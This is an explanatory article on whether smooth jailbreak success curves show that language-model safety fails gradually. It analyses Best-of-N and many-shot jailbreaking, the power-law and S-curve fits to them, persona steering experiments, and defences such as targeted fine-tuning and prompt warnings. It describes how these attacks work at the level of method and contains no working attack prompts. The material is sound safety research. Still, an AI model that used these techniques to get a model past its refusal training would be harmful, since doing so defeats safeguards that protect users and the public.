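# Do smooth jailbreak success curves show that language model safety fails gradually?

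## What a smooth attack curve is claimed to show

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer first trains it on a huge amount of writing, which produces a base model, and then trains it again to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. The second part of that later stage, called refusal training, makes refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely, but doesn't reduce the probability of a harmful answer to zero. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) sent randomly disturbed harmful requests to two versions of one open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The base version gave a harmful answer to a typical disturbed request about half the time. For the version with refusal training, the fitted figure is close to 1%.

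A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give a harmful answer it would otherwise refuse. The disputed curves come from two kinds of jailbreak. In Best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker tries many random alterations of the same request until one works, and the success rate rises with the number of attempts. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills one long prompt with example dialogues in which an assistant complies, and the success rate rises with the number of examples. Both curves are smooth enough for researchers to fit simple formulas to them. The dispute is over whether this smoothness shows that the safety behaviour fails gradually, or whether averaging makes a more abrupt failure look smooth.

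### Counting successes

A request is one harmful question or task in its original wording. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) uses 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection. A variant is a randomly altered but still intelligible form of a request, which papers often call an "augmentation". An attempt is one variant sent to the model and the answer it receives. Each attempt is a separate conversation, so earlier attempts cannot affect later answers. In the many-shot attack, a shot is one example dialogue that the attacker puts before the real question.

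A judge then decides whether each answer counts as harmful. The judge is usually another language model, sometimes with people checking its work, and the choice of judge can greatly change the measured rate. Biroli ran two automated judges over the same answers. The lenient one flagged 4.4% as harmful and the strict one flagged 0.3%. In a blind human audit, people agreed with only 14% of the lenient judge's flags and with 79% of the strict judge's. The Qwen percentages above come from the lenient judge, so they are better read as a contrast between two models than as rates of real harm.

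Temperature controls how random a model's answers are. At temperature 0, the model picks the most probable continuation at every step, so it gives nearly the same answer each time. At temperature 1, it picks continuations at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same variant can get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on another.

The attack success rate, ASR@N, is the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts yields a harmful answer. At N = 10,000, a request that yields a harmful answer once counts as much as one that yields a harmful answer on every attempt. The single-attempt rate, p, is the chance that one attempt on a given request succeeds, and it differs from request to request.

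A power law is a relation of the form y = a·x^(−b). Hughes and colleagues fitted one in which x is the number of attempts and y is minus the natural logarithm of the success rate:

−ln(ASR@N) = a·N^(−b)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a − b·log N, which is a straight line when log y is plotted against log N. The exponent b sets how steeply the line falls, and the intercept, log a, is its height at N = 1. The numbers below are invented. They use a = 3.2 and b = 0.301, so every tenfold increase in attempts halves y.

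| Attempts N | ASR@N | y = −ln(ASR@N) | log₁₀ N | log₁₀ y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 3.2 | 0 | 0.505 |
| 10 | 20% | 1.6 | 1 | 0.204 |
| 100 | 45% | 0.8 | 2 | −0.097 |
| 1,000 | 67% | 0.4 | 3 | −0.398 |
| 10,000 | 82% | 0.2 | 4 | −0.699 |

The success rate climbs and then flattens when plotted directly. In the two right-hand columns, each step is +1 horizontally and −0.301 vertically, so the five points lie on a line. Extending that line to 100,000 attempts would give a y of 0.1 and a success rate of about 90%. Towards the bottom of the table, y is also nearly equal to the share of requests for which no attempt has yet succeeded (0.2 against 18% in the last row). The far end of the line therefore mostly reflects the hardest requests in the test set.

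Hughes and colleagues extended their fitted lines from 1,000 attempts to 10,000, and their predictions were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points for text attacks on 2024 models. Biroli argues that the line is slightly curved, with an exponent that rises slowly as the number of attempts, N, grows. Many-shot curves instead plot the number of shots on the horizontal axis and, often, the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer on the vertical axis. This is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer, so a lower value means the answer is more likely.

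### Why the manner of failure matters

An overloaded steel beam bends permanently before a still greater load breaks it, and engineers use the bending as a warning. NASA's strength standard for spaceflight structures (2022) starts from the limit load, the greatest load that a part is expected to meet in service. If that is 100 units, a metal part must hold at least 140 without breaking. It must also hold 100 or 125, depending on how engineers test it, without harmful permanent bending. Glass breaks without first bending permanently, and the standard sets no bending requirement for it. Glass on robotic missions must hold 300 units, or 500 if it is unpressurised and engineers rely on calculation without a load test. NASA gives brittleness as one reason glass is hard to design for.

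So engineers can set a safety margin for a material that fails abruptly, but the margin must be larger and the testing more demanding. For both materials, the margin depends on a load that engineers can measure and whose maximum in service they know. The standard requires well-defined limit loads before any of its factors apply. It is much less clear what corresponds to the load for a language model. It could be the number of attempts or the number of shots. The closest match to a force on a beam would be how far a reworded request lies from the original, but that distance has no agreed unit.

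Nuclear regulators address the same worry under the name "cliff edges". Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects site operators to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an installation is safe. ONR's consultation draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) includes the principle that a small change in the assumed hazard or in the state of the plant should not disproportionately increase risk. Operators should find the point at which the plant would lose its safety functions, and take account of its margins.

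Several groups want safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes how they are borrowing the idea from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says a safety case has objectives, arguments, evidence and a scope within which it holds. For a system with dangerous capabilities, one option is to argue that it will not use them to cause catastrophic harm. That is a claim about how the model tends to act in situations most of which nobody has tested. To support it, results from tested inputs have to carry over to similar untested ones, and how well they do depends on how much the model's behaviour varies between similar inputs.

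Among inputs close to one request, the local boundary separates those the model refuses from those it answers. A boundary is step-like if a very small change in the input raises the chance of failure from near zero to near one. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) examines local boundaries in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, using small rewordings that keep the meaning. The models complied only 4–5% of the time overall, but the rate varied widely between groups of similar inputs. A mixture of refusals and answers among near-identical wordings does not by itself establish a step, since randomness in the model's responses would also produce a mixture.

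### Graceful and forecastable

People who find a smooth curve reassuring may have either of two properties in mind. Graceful degradation means that small changes in the input lead to small increases in failure. Forecastability means that we can predict the failure rate under untested conditions from measurements that are easy to make. The steel beam has both properties, which is perhaps why they are so easy to confuse.

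Radioactive decay is predictable in large samples, but it is not gradual for any single atom. An unstable atom does not weaken before it decays, and no measurement can predict when it will decay. Yet if a sample contains a million atoms with a half-life of one hour, about 500,000 will remain after an hour, and the count will nearly always be within 1,000 of that figure. Other processes are gradual but hard to predict. A footpath, for example, wears away by tiny amounts, at a pace that depends on how many people will walk on it next year.

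Which property matters depends on the decision. If a company wants to know how many of its test requests will have been jailbroken after 10,000 attempts, it needs a forecast of the total, and the example of the atoms shows that it could have one without graceful degradation. An accurate forecast is no evidence that a slightly unusual prompt will bring only slightly worse behaviour, so a company making that argument has to show graceful degradation itself. Where a single harmful answer could do serious damage, the total may be the wrong quantity to forecast.

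The comparison is limited because requests differ from one another, whereas atoms of one kind are identical and their number falls exponentially, by the same fraction every hour. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, point out that if attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts on one request fail is (1 − p)^N, which also falls exponentially. The average over a test set can nevertheless follow a power law if enough requests have a very small p. A closer analogy is a rock containing many kinds of atom, some with half-lives of minutes and some of centuries. The mixture decays more and more slowly as the short-lived kinds run out, although each atom's chance of decaying in the next hour stays the same. A test set of 159 requests is also tiny compared with the number of atoms in a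 rock, so its few hardest requests can change the shape of the curve at large N.

### Three pictures behind one curve

Suppose, then, that a curve is smooth. At least three different things could be happening to the individual requests.

One possibility is that safety weakens gradually. Each request becomes a little more likely to get a harmful answer as the prompt moves further from ordinary use, through more shots or heavier alteration, and there is no single point at which safety fails. Graceful degradation would be an accurate description of this case.

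Another is scattered boundaries, where every request has a step-like boundary but the steps lie at different levels of pressure. For example, with five requests and five levels of pressure, one request might switch at each level from never getting a harmful answer to always getting one. The average success rate would then be 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. Five requests could also all weaken gradually, each with a 20% chance of a harmful answer at the lowest level and 20 points more at every level after that. Their average would be the same, so the averaged curve can't be used to distinguish the two groups.

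In the remaining interpretation, each attempt on a given request is independent and has the same probability of success, p, whatever the variant. Success rises with N only because the attacker makes more attempts, while the model gets no weaker. With p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and above 99% after 500.

For Best-of-N attacks, averaging is a problem even within a single request. If the attacker takes one answer per variant, the request's success curve depends only on p, the average success rate across its variants. Biroli makes this point mathematically in his model, where differences in the odds between variants have no effect on ASR@N. For example, a p of 1% gives the same curve whether one variant in a hundred always works and the rest never do, or every variant works 1% of the time.

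What does separate the pictures is sending the same variant again and again. Take one request with p = 1%, make 100 variants and collect 300 answers to each, the grid that Biroli used. The expected results, in invented round numbers, are these:

| Picture | Harmful answers out of 300, variant by variant | Total out of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual weakening | From 0 for the lightest alterations, rising steadily to 6 for the heaviest | 300 |
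| Scattered boundaries | 300 for one variant, 0 for the other 99 | 300 |
| Lottery | About 3 for every variant | 300 |

Real data could fall between these rows, and two practical problems can spoil the test. First, answers at temperature 0 have almost no randomness, so almost every variant will work either always or never, whichever picture holds at higher temperatures. Hughes and colleagues saw this split when they repeated successful variants at temperature 0. Second, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would report about 3 successes in 300 tries for every variant of a request that the model never answers harmfully, which is the same pattern a lottery would produce.

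The corresponding test for many-shot attacks is to keep one request fixed, add examples step by step and collect many answers at each length. A success rate that rises from 2% to 5% to 12% would point to gradual weakening, while a jump from near zero to near 100%, at a length that differs between requests, would point to scattered boundaries. If each attempt had a fixed chance of success, adding examples would not change the rate, so fixed odds cannot explain a rising many-shot curve, though they could still explain a Best-of-N curve. The two attacks may need different explanations even where their curves look alike.

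## Many-shot jailbreaking: success rising with the number of examples

The first of the smooth curves came from many-shot jailbreaking, which Anil, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic and several universities described in April 2024. Their paper, *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tested prompts with up to 256 examples. Prompts of that length had only just become possible, because during 2023 the context window, the longest input a model can take, grew from the length of a long essay to that of several novels.

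### Five models and three kinds of test

Most experiments used Anthropic's Claude 2.0. One set of questions contained requests for help with harmful activities in four categories, such as deception and the sale of illegal goods. Another contained yes/no questions testing for malign personality traits such as psychopathy. The third contained harmless questions, and the model failed if it insulted the user. The researchers also ran the psychopathy questions on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B.

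"Many-shot Jailbreaking" measured failure by the share of harmful answers and by the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer prepared in advance. Claude 2.0 judged whether answers to the harmful-activity questions were harmful, and it agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test answers.

In their summary, the attack "doesn't work at all with 5 shots" and works consistently with 256. The detailed figures are less uniform. For the harmful-activity questions, Anil and colleagues give these percentages of harmful answers:

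| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

Every entry is a multiple of 1/256, so each category probably had 256 questions, which would make 0.4% a single answer. Insults were much easier to elicit. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about 8 examples and more than 90% of the time after 256. About 128 examples brought all five models close to 100% on the psychopathy questions.

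A separate group within the team repeated the attack on 200 HarmBench requests, using its own code and GPT-4 as the judge. With 128 examples, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to 31% of the requests. The best other attack in the comparison succeeded on 2%.

### A power law in log-probability

The formula that Anil and colleagues fitted is

−E[ln P(harmful answer | n shots)] = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of shots, P is the probability that the model assigns to the prepared harmful answer, and E is an average. The exponent α sets how fast the average falls. K is a floor that the average approaches but never crosses as the attacker adds examples, and C is the average's height above K when there is one example. With K = 0 this is an ordinary power law, while a positive K makes the straight line level off.

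Each point on the curve is an average over different final questions and random draws of the examples before them. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) it reads, so one pass through a long prompt gives a score for every answer in it. The hundredth answer, for example, is scored with ninety-nine examples before it. Each prompt therefore supplies a point at every length, each for a different question. The researchers average these points over many overlapping prompts, so the curve does not show how the score for any one question changes as examples are added.

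Sharp boundaries scattered across different numbers of examples could produce exactly such a curve. Suppose each question has a negative log-likelihood of 10, a probability of about 1 in 22,000, until the prompt reaches its own critical number of examples, when the value drops to practically zero. If half of the remaining questions switch each time the number of examples doubles, the average runs 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25. This is an exact power law with an exponent of 1, even though no question weakens gradually.

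Other formulas also fit the data. Anil and colleagues found that the power law held only once there were enough examples. On the psychopathy questions, a "bounded" power law, which starts out flat, fit better with few examples, though they note that this may be just because it has an extra constant. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared both formulas with a logistic curve and with one that treats the model as updating its beliefs about which task it faces. On seven instruction-tuned models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the typical error was 16–17% of the average probability for all four formulas, and most of the differences between them were not statistically significant.

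Formulas that fit the curves about equally well differed in how well they predicted later points. Arora and colleagues trained small models on artificial data and fitted the four formulas to the models' curves. When they used all the points, every formula had an error of 2.7–2.8%. When they fitted only the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest, the error was 4.9% for the belief-updating formula, 6.2% for the power law, 8.1% for the logistic curve and 11.4% for the bounded power law.

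### How a smooth law can look like a threshold

Suppose that one yes/no question follows the law exactly, with the invented constants C = 20, α = 1 and K = 0. Then P = exp(−20/n), which gives these values:

| Shots n | −ln P | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 in a billion |
| 5 | 4 | 2% |
| 10 | 2 | 14% |
| 20 | 1 | 37% |
| 50 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 256 | 0.08 | 92% |

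The middle column halves each time the number of examples doubles, with no abrupt change at any point. But someone who asked a few hundred questions like this one and counted the harmful answers would probably see none with one example, a handful with 5 and a clear majority with 50. They could naturally conclude that the safety training gives way somewhere between 5 and 50 examples.

A larger exponent makes the change more abrupt. If P = exp(−(20/n)^4), the chance of a harmful answer is about one in nine million at 10 shots, 37% at 20 and 94% at 40. The negative logarithm of P is still a straight line on logarithmic axes, so a straight line does not show that safety fails gradually. Whether failure looks gradual depends on the exponent and on whether one looks at probabilities or their logarithms.

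The logarithmic measure has an advantage for forecasting, which is why Anil and colleagues chose it. In the first formula, −ln P falls from 20 to 10 as the examples increase from one to two, but the chance of a harmful answer stays below 1 in 20,000, so a test of ordinary size would record no harmful answers. A developer who can read the model's probabilities could predict the failure before any harmful answer appeared.

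Turning the published averages back into success rates is harder than this example suggests. Exponentiating an average logarithm gives a geometric mean, which a few very small values can greatly reduce. If one question has a 90% chance of a harmful answer and another has a 0.01% chance, the ordinary average is 45% but the geometric mean is just under 1%. A minority of questions that rarely get harmful answers can therefore keep the average negative log-likelihood high even when the success rate is already high.

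The conversion does not work for long answers. A yes/no answer is one word, so its probability is close to the chance that the model answers harmfully. For the harmful-activity questions, P is the probability of one particular text, and the model could word an equally harmful answer in many other ways. Anil and colleagues plot values between roughly 400 and 560 for these questions, with up to 64 examples. Even 400 corresponds to a probability of about 10^(−174), yet with 64 examples Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to between 14% and 37% of the questions.

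The falling curve for those questions shows only that the prepared answers became less improbable. These answers came from the same source as the examples, so some of the fall may come from the model picking up their style and format rather than becoming more willing to comply. The yes/no tests are better evidence about the shape of the curve, but they measure a much milder kind of failure.

### The same curve without the harm

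In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Given a list of English words with their French translations, for instance, a model will translate the next word. In *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a post that accompanied the paper, Anthropic suggests that the attack is a special case of in-context learning.

Anil and colleagues tested the base model from which Anthropic had made Claude 2.0 on six question sets unrelated to safety, including trivia and common-sense reasoning. The negative log-likelihood of the correct answers also fell along power laws as the number of examples grew. This weakens the case that a smooth curve shows safety behaviour failing gradually. The base model had no refusal training, so the smoothness is more likely to come from how models learn from examples than from how refusals break down.

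Anil and colleagues also offer a simplified mathematical model of why the curve might be a power law. In this model, one part of the network averages the information from all the examples, and the rest of the network responds to that average. Because the examples are drawn at random, the average in any one prompt differs from its long-run value by an amount proportional to 1/√n. These differences largely cancel over many prompts, so the mean success probability approaches its limit with a gap proportional to 1/n. The power law therefore describes the mean over many draws of examples. When n is large, the success probabilities of individual prompts vary around that mean by more than the gap between the mean and its limit.

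The same analysis describes a second mechanism that does not depend on averaging. The network also gives some weight to the token that opens every prompt, and this weight shrinks roughly as 1/n as examples are added. The researchers left testing both mechanisms to later work.

Like the results on trivia questions, the effect of model size is consistent with the idea that the attack exploits a general ability to learn from examples. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents and needed fewer examples to reach a given success rate. But this pattern is not universal. On TruthfulQA (factual questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), the results for an older family of models fit a formula in which size changes the floor but not the exponent.

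### Training raised the curve without flattening it

If the attack follows a power law, a defence can raise the curve's starting height (the intercept) or reduce the exponent, which makes the curve fall more slowly. Anil and colleagues tracked the intercept and exponent during supervised learning, in which a model imitates sample answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it receives rewards for preferred ones. Both raised the intercept, making a harmful answer less likely when the prompt held few examples or none, but neither reduced the exponent.

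With the invented constants from the yes/no example, training that doubled C from 20 to 40 would double the number of examples an attacker needs for any given success rate. A 37% chance of a harmful answer would take 40 examples instead of 20, and a 92% chance would take 512 instead of 256. If training instead halved the exponent from 1 to 0.5 and left C at 20, a 37% chance would take 400 examples and a 92% chance about 65,500. With an exponent of zero, extra examples would not help the attacker.

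The researchers then trained models on harmless responses to attack prompts with up to ten examples, and tested them on prompts with up to 30. Again, the intercept rose and the exponent stayed about the same. The training "merely delayed the jailbreak", according to Anthropic's post.

Raising the intercept can still greatly increase the number of examples an attack needs. The intercept is a logarithm, so with K = 0 each unit added to it multiplies that number by e^(1/α). This factor is 2.7 if α is 1 and about 22,000 if α is 0.1, which could put the attack beyond any context window. Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might be enough to protect a model with a limited window, but they worry that an attacker can lower the intercept again by combining many-shot prompts with other jailbreaks.

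The paper has no error bars, so it is also hard to judge how constant the exponent was. The researchers argue that seeing the same trend on several datasets matters more than a precise result on one. Arora and colleagues add some support from a different model family. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the tuned version began with a lower probability of unsafe behaviour, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back.

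Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a different result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. Panickssery had also worked on the original paper. They reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B, with at most 48 examples, and then fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 conversations that mixed ordinary dialogue with refusals at the end of many-shot attacks. The curve became much flatter on one of four datasets and stopped falling on the other three. Fine-tuning raised the rate of appropriate answers to the longest insult prompts from 3–4% to 97–100%.

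Ackerman and Panickssery think their training generalised better because it varied the speaker labels in the example dialogues. After the training, their model also did as well as before on an artificial task that it could solve only by learning from examples. This is evidence against the original paper's concern that developers might not be able to block the attack without damaging in-context learning.

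But their evidence covers one small model with a context window of only 8,192 tokens. On the dataset where the curve still sloped, they projected that jailbreaks would begin at around 256 examples, which would need a window about four times as long. The exponent can evidently change, at least over a short range, so the 2024 finding shouldn't be taken as a law about training in general.

A written warning worked better against many-shot jailbreaking on Claude 2.0 than any of the training that Anil and colleagues tried. When they placed a short warning before and after prompts with 205 examples, the share of harmful answers fell from 61% to 2%. Putting 20 sample refusals before the prompt reduced it only to 54%. They had not yet measured whether the warning made the model worse at harmless tasks.

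The warning consisted of two brief passages in a prompt that could run to nearly 70,000 tokens, yet it cut the failure rate by a factor of thirty while the number of examples stayed the same. This makes it harder to treat the number of examples like the load on a beam, because a curve measured with one surrounding text may not predict the failure rate with another.

### Later models

Experiments on newer models have found less regular curves. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They measured success rates on 50 clearly harmful questions and repeated each experiment with five random orderings of the examples. When the prompt began with a malicious instruction, success peaked early, at 512–1,024 tokens, fell as the prompt grew longer, and rose again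 near the maximum length. When it began with a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt neared the maximum length.

Kim and colleagues also filled prompts of the same length with 128, 512 or 2,048 examples. The success rate depended mainly on prompt length and much less on the number of examples. They conclude that something other than in-context learning is involved, because in-context learning alone should not make an attack less effective as examples are added. A curve fitted only to the short prompts would not have predicted the fall or the rebound.

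The smooth fits may have excluded this region, because Arora and colleagues used only the first 90% of each context window after noticing that many models deteriorated near the end. Kim and colleagues saw their sharpest rise close to the maximum length. The difference in measures could also explain part of the disagreement, because log-likelihood can improve steadily while the judged answers do not. *PANDAS* (2025) also found that success rates do not always rise with more examples, and suggests that developers may have trained some newer open models against attacks of particular lengths.

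In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) ran many-shot attacks on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoning models that work through a problem in text before they answer. In arithmetic tests, where the examples pushed the models towards a wrong answer, longer attacks succeeded more often. At any fixed length, however, the success rate tended towards zero as the models used more computation for reasoning.

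The attack succeeded less than 5% of the time on harmful requests. Its success rate reached 25% on a reworded version of the same requests, where more reasoning did not clearly help. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since it was often unclear whether answering a reworded request broke the rules. Their arithmetic results suggest that researchers need to report how much reasoning a model did alongside its many-shot curve, because the same prompt can lie on the steep part of the curve at one reasoning setting and near zero at another.

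The Llama, Qwen and o1 models all date from 2024. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports a success rate of 0% with 256 examples for a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but only because filters in OpenAI's programming interface blocked the prompts before the model could respond. This is good news about the plain form of the attack, but it does not show whether the model's own curve has become flatter, as in the experiment by Ackerman and Panickssery, or has only moved up.

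## Persona experiments: gradual evidence, sudden change of behaviour

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) modelled the probability of an answer on five sets of yes/no personality questions, whereas Anil and colleagues had modelled the average logarithm of that probability. In this account, each example adds a little evidence, but the model's answers change mostly within a limited range of prompt lengths.

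Each question shows the model a statement and asks whether it is something the model would say. Three sets of questions test for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and two test for forms of moral nihilism. "Yes" matches the persona in half the questions and "no" in the other half, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B with up to 128 examples. Bigelow and colleagues repeated them on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They also tested Llama-3.1-70B, which began to match the personas after only a few examples.

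### From prior odds to an S-shaped curve

The derivation starts from two hypotheses, that the assistant in the dialogue has the target persona and that it does not. The odds are the probability of the first divided by the probability of the second. Their natural logarithm, the log-odds, is 0 when the first hypothesis has a probability of 50%, about −4.6 at 1% and about +4.6 at 99%.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, multiplies the prior odds by a ratio: how probable the examples are under the first hypothesis, divided by how probable they are under the second. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

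log-odds after N examples = prior log-odds + evidence from the examples

The prior log-odds, b, describe the model before it has seen any examples, and are well below zero for a persona that safety training suppresses. Bigelow and colleagues assume that every example that contradicts a hypothesis counts against it equally. All the examples in these prompts match the persona, so none count against the persona hypothesis and all N count against its rival. On that assumption alone, the evidence for the persona would grow in proportion to N.

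Earlier many-shot experiments suggest that later examples count for less. If the negative log-likelihood of the nth example falls as n^(−α), with α between 0 and 1, the total over N examples grows roughly as N^(1−α). Bigelow and colleagues discount the evidence to match, which gives

log-odds = b + γ·N^(1−α)

where γ sets the strength of the evidence. Converting log-odds back into a probability gives

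P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − γ·N^(1−α)))

This is an S-shaped curve. The table uses the invented constants b = −6, γ = 0.9 and 1 − α = 0.6.

| Examples N | Log-odds | Chance of a persona-matching answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.0 | 0.2% |
| 1 | −5.1 | 0.6% |
| 8 | −2.9 | 5% |
| 16 | −1.2 | 22% |
| 24 | 0.1 | 51% |
| 32 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 64 | 4.9 | 99% |

The first example adds 0.9 to the log-odds and the twenty-fourth only about 0.15, yet the answers change fastest around the twenty-fourth. Near 50%, each further example raises the chance by about 4 percentage points, compared with less than half a point for the first example and less than a tenth of a point for an extra one after 64. Going from 5% to 95% takes nearly 40 more examples, so the change is fast but continuous, and no single example switches the model's behaviour.

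The formula takes its exponent from the many-shot power law, but the resulting curve is not a power law. In the table's example, −ln P is 2.9 at 8 examples, 1.5 at 16, 0.26 at 32 and 0.007 at 64. A power law with no floor would divide it by the same factor at each doubling. The S-curve is also finite with no examples, where the power law goes to infinity. Two formulas can therefore fit similar measurements but give different predictions for very short or very long prompts.

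### Moving the turning point

Behaviour turns where the log-odds cross zero and the persona-matching answer becomes the more likely one. Setting the formula to zero and solving for N gives the turning point:

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

With the constants above, N* is about 24 examples.

If log-odds add up, anything that shifts b should move the turning point by a calculable amount. Bigelow and colleagues tested this with activation steering, which changes the numbers that a network computes at an intermediate layer. They averaged those numbers separately for answers that matched the persona and answers that didn't, then added m times the difference between the averages at one layer. In the formula, this adds a·m to the log-odds, where the constant a is how strongly the model responds to steering.

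In the invented example, a shift of +3 moves the turning point from 24 examples to about 7, and a shift of −3 moves it to about 46. With 24 examples in the prompt, the chance of a matching answer is 96% after the +3 shift and 5% after the −3 shift.

The measured curves moved in this way. With four fitted constants for each model and question set, the formula described average behaviour at 25 prompt lengths and 29 steering strengths. On Llama-3.1-8B, its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities. Predicted and measured turning points correlated at 0.97 on Llama and Gemma, and at 0.91 on Qwen.

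Bigelow and colleagues warn that slight changes in the prompt or the steering can cause sudden and dramatic changes in behaviour. The size of the change depends on the distance from the turning point. For example, the written warning that cut Claude 2.0's harmful answers from 61% to 2% lowered the log-odds by about 4.3, if the share is treated as a single probability. The same reduction in log-odds would lower a 99.9% failure rate only to about 93%.

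Steering worked predictably only within limits. On Llama-3.1-8B, the additive rule held for strengths between −3 and 3 on the first three question sets and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two. With much stronger steering, the rate of matching answers moved towards 50%, as if the model were guessing, even when the prompt contained many examples. The rule would have predicted nearly 100% for strong steering towards the persona, so its smooth fit within the range did not show how the model would behave outside it. On another small model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

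The shift also has to persist. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal state once, at the end of a list of coin tosses, so that it expected more heads or more tails. In two models with 8 billion parameters, sixteen further tosses undid most of the change, but a neutral passage of the same length did not. A newer model with 27 billion parameters retained the change about as well as it retained evidence from real tosses. Bigelow and colleagues applied their steering throughout, so a constant added to the log-odds could describe its effect.

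### An earlier law and the effect of safety training

The belief-updating formula of Arora and colleagues, which they first published in 2024, rests on a similar idea. Their model is uncertain which of two tasks produced the examples. The target task gives each example a probability P⁺, and the alternative gives it a lower probability, P⁻. If w is the weight on the target task after n examples, the formula amounts to

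P = w·P⁺ + (1 − w)·P⁻

log-odds of w = ln(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + K·n·ln(P⁺/P⁻)

Here ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the prior probabilities of the two tasks, and K measures how efficiently the model learns from each example. The curve is again S-shaped, but it runs between a floor, P⁻, and a ceiling, P⁺.

In this version, evidence grows in direct proportion to the number of examples, so if safety training doubles the prior log-odds against a behaviour, an attacker needs twice as many examples to bring w to 50%. Under the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, with the exponent of 0.6 used above, the attacker would need about 3.2 times as many to reach the turning point.

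Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and concluded that alignment training lowers the model's prior for a harmful task but leaves intact its ability to learn the task from examples.

Some of their fitted constants complicate this conclusion. On the three persona sets, the ceilings were between 53% and 63% for the base model and between 98% and 100% for the tuned one, so tuning had apparently made the model better at following a persona once the examples established it. On HarmBench, tuning lowered the ceiling from 85% to 39%, so it changed more than the prior.

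The HarmBench constants are less reliable, however, because the law fitted those curves badly. For the tuned 8B model, the typical error was 19% of the average probability on HarmBench and about 2% on the persona sets. For the 405B model, it was 35% and about 1%. Arora and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed opening phrase on HarmBench, so compliance that began differently would not have counted. Because the error is relative to the average probability, the percentages also exaggerate the gap if that phrase was usually unlikely. Even so, the law fits the personality questions much more closely than the requests for harmful help.

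Arora and colleagues' experiments on small models trained from scratch suggest that the amount of fine-tuning matters. Light fine-tuning on one task mainly changed the prior, while heavier fine-tuning also reduced the models' knowledge of the other tasks. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before the suppressed tasks stopped coming back. Arora and colleagues suggest that developers may use too little computation for instruction tuning, relative to pretraining, to remove a behaviour. This is compatible with Ackerman and Panickssery's result, in which targeted training did flatten the curve.

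A good fit does not establish that a model updates beliefs in the way the formulas describe. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this, because formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted their data equally well. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) fitted nearly the same S-curve to a task unrelated to safety. Llama-3.1-8B read sequences of words that followed the connections of a hidden grid or ring, and had to predict the next word. The turning point for the grid came later when more of the text came from the ring, as the belief account predicts. Tests inside the network suggested that the model was both inferring the hidden structure and copying recent word pairs.

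### Forecasting from short prompts

The correlation of 0.98 shows that the formula can fill in missing steering strengths. Bigelow and colleagues left out up to three neighbouring strengths at a time and predicted those curves from the rest. The data they fitted still included prompts of every length, up to 128 examples, so they did not test whether the formula can predict the effect of 64 examples from tests with only 8, which a safety team might want to know.

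Correlation is also a weak test of the predictions here. Many of the measured probabilities lie close to 0 or 1, so a predicted curve that turns in roughly the right place will correlate highly with them. Even a consistent error in the predicted turning points may not lower the correlation.

The sudden change in behaviour is harder to forecast from short prompts alone. The three curves below have different exponents on N, and their invented constants were chosen to make them agree exactly at 1 and 8 examples. They stay within one percentage point of each other at every prompt length up to 8 examples.

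| Exponent 1 − α | b | γ | Turning point N* | Chance at 24 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −5.42 | 0.32 | 17 | 90% |
| 0.6 | −6.00 | 0.90 | 24 | 51% |
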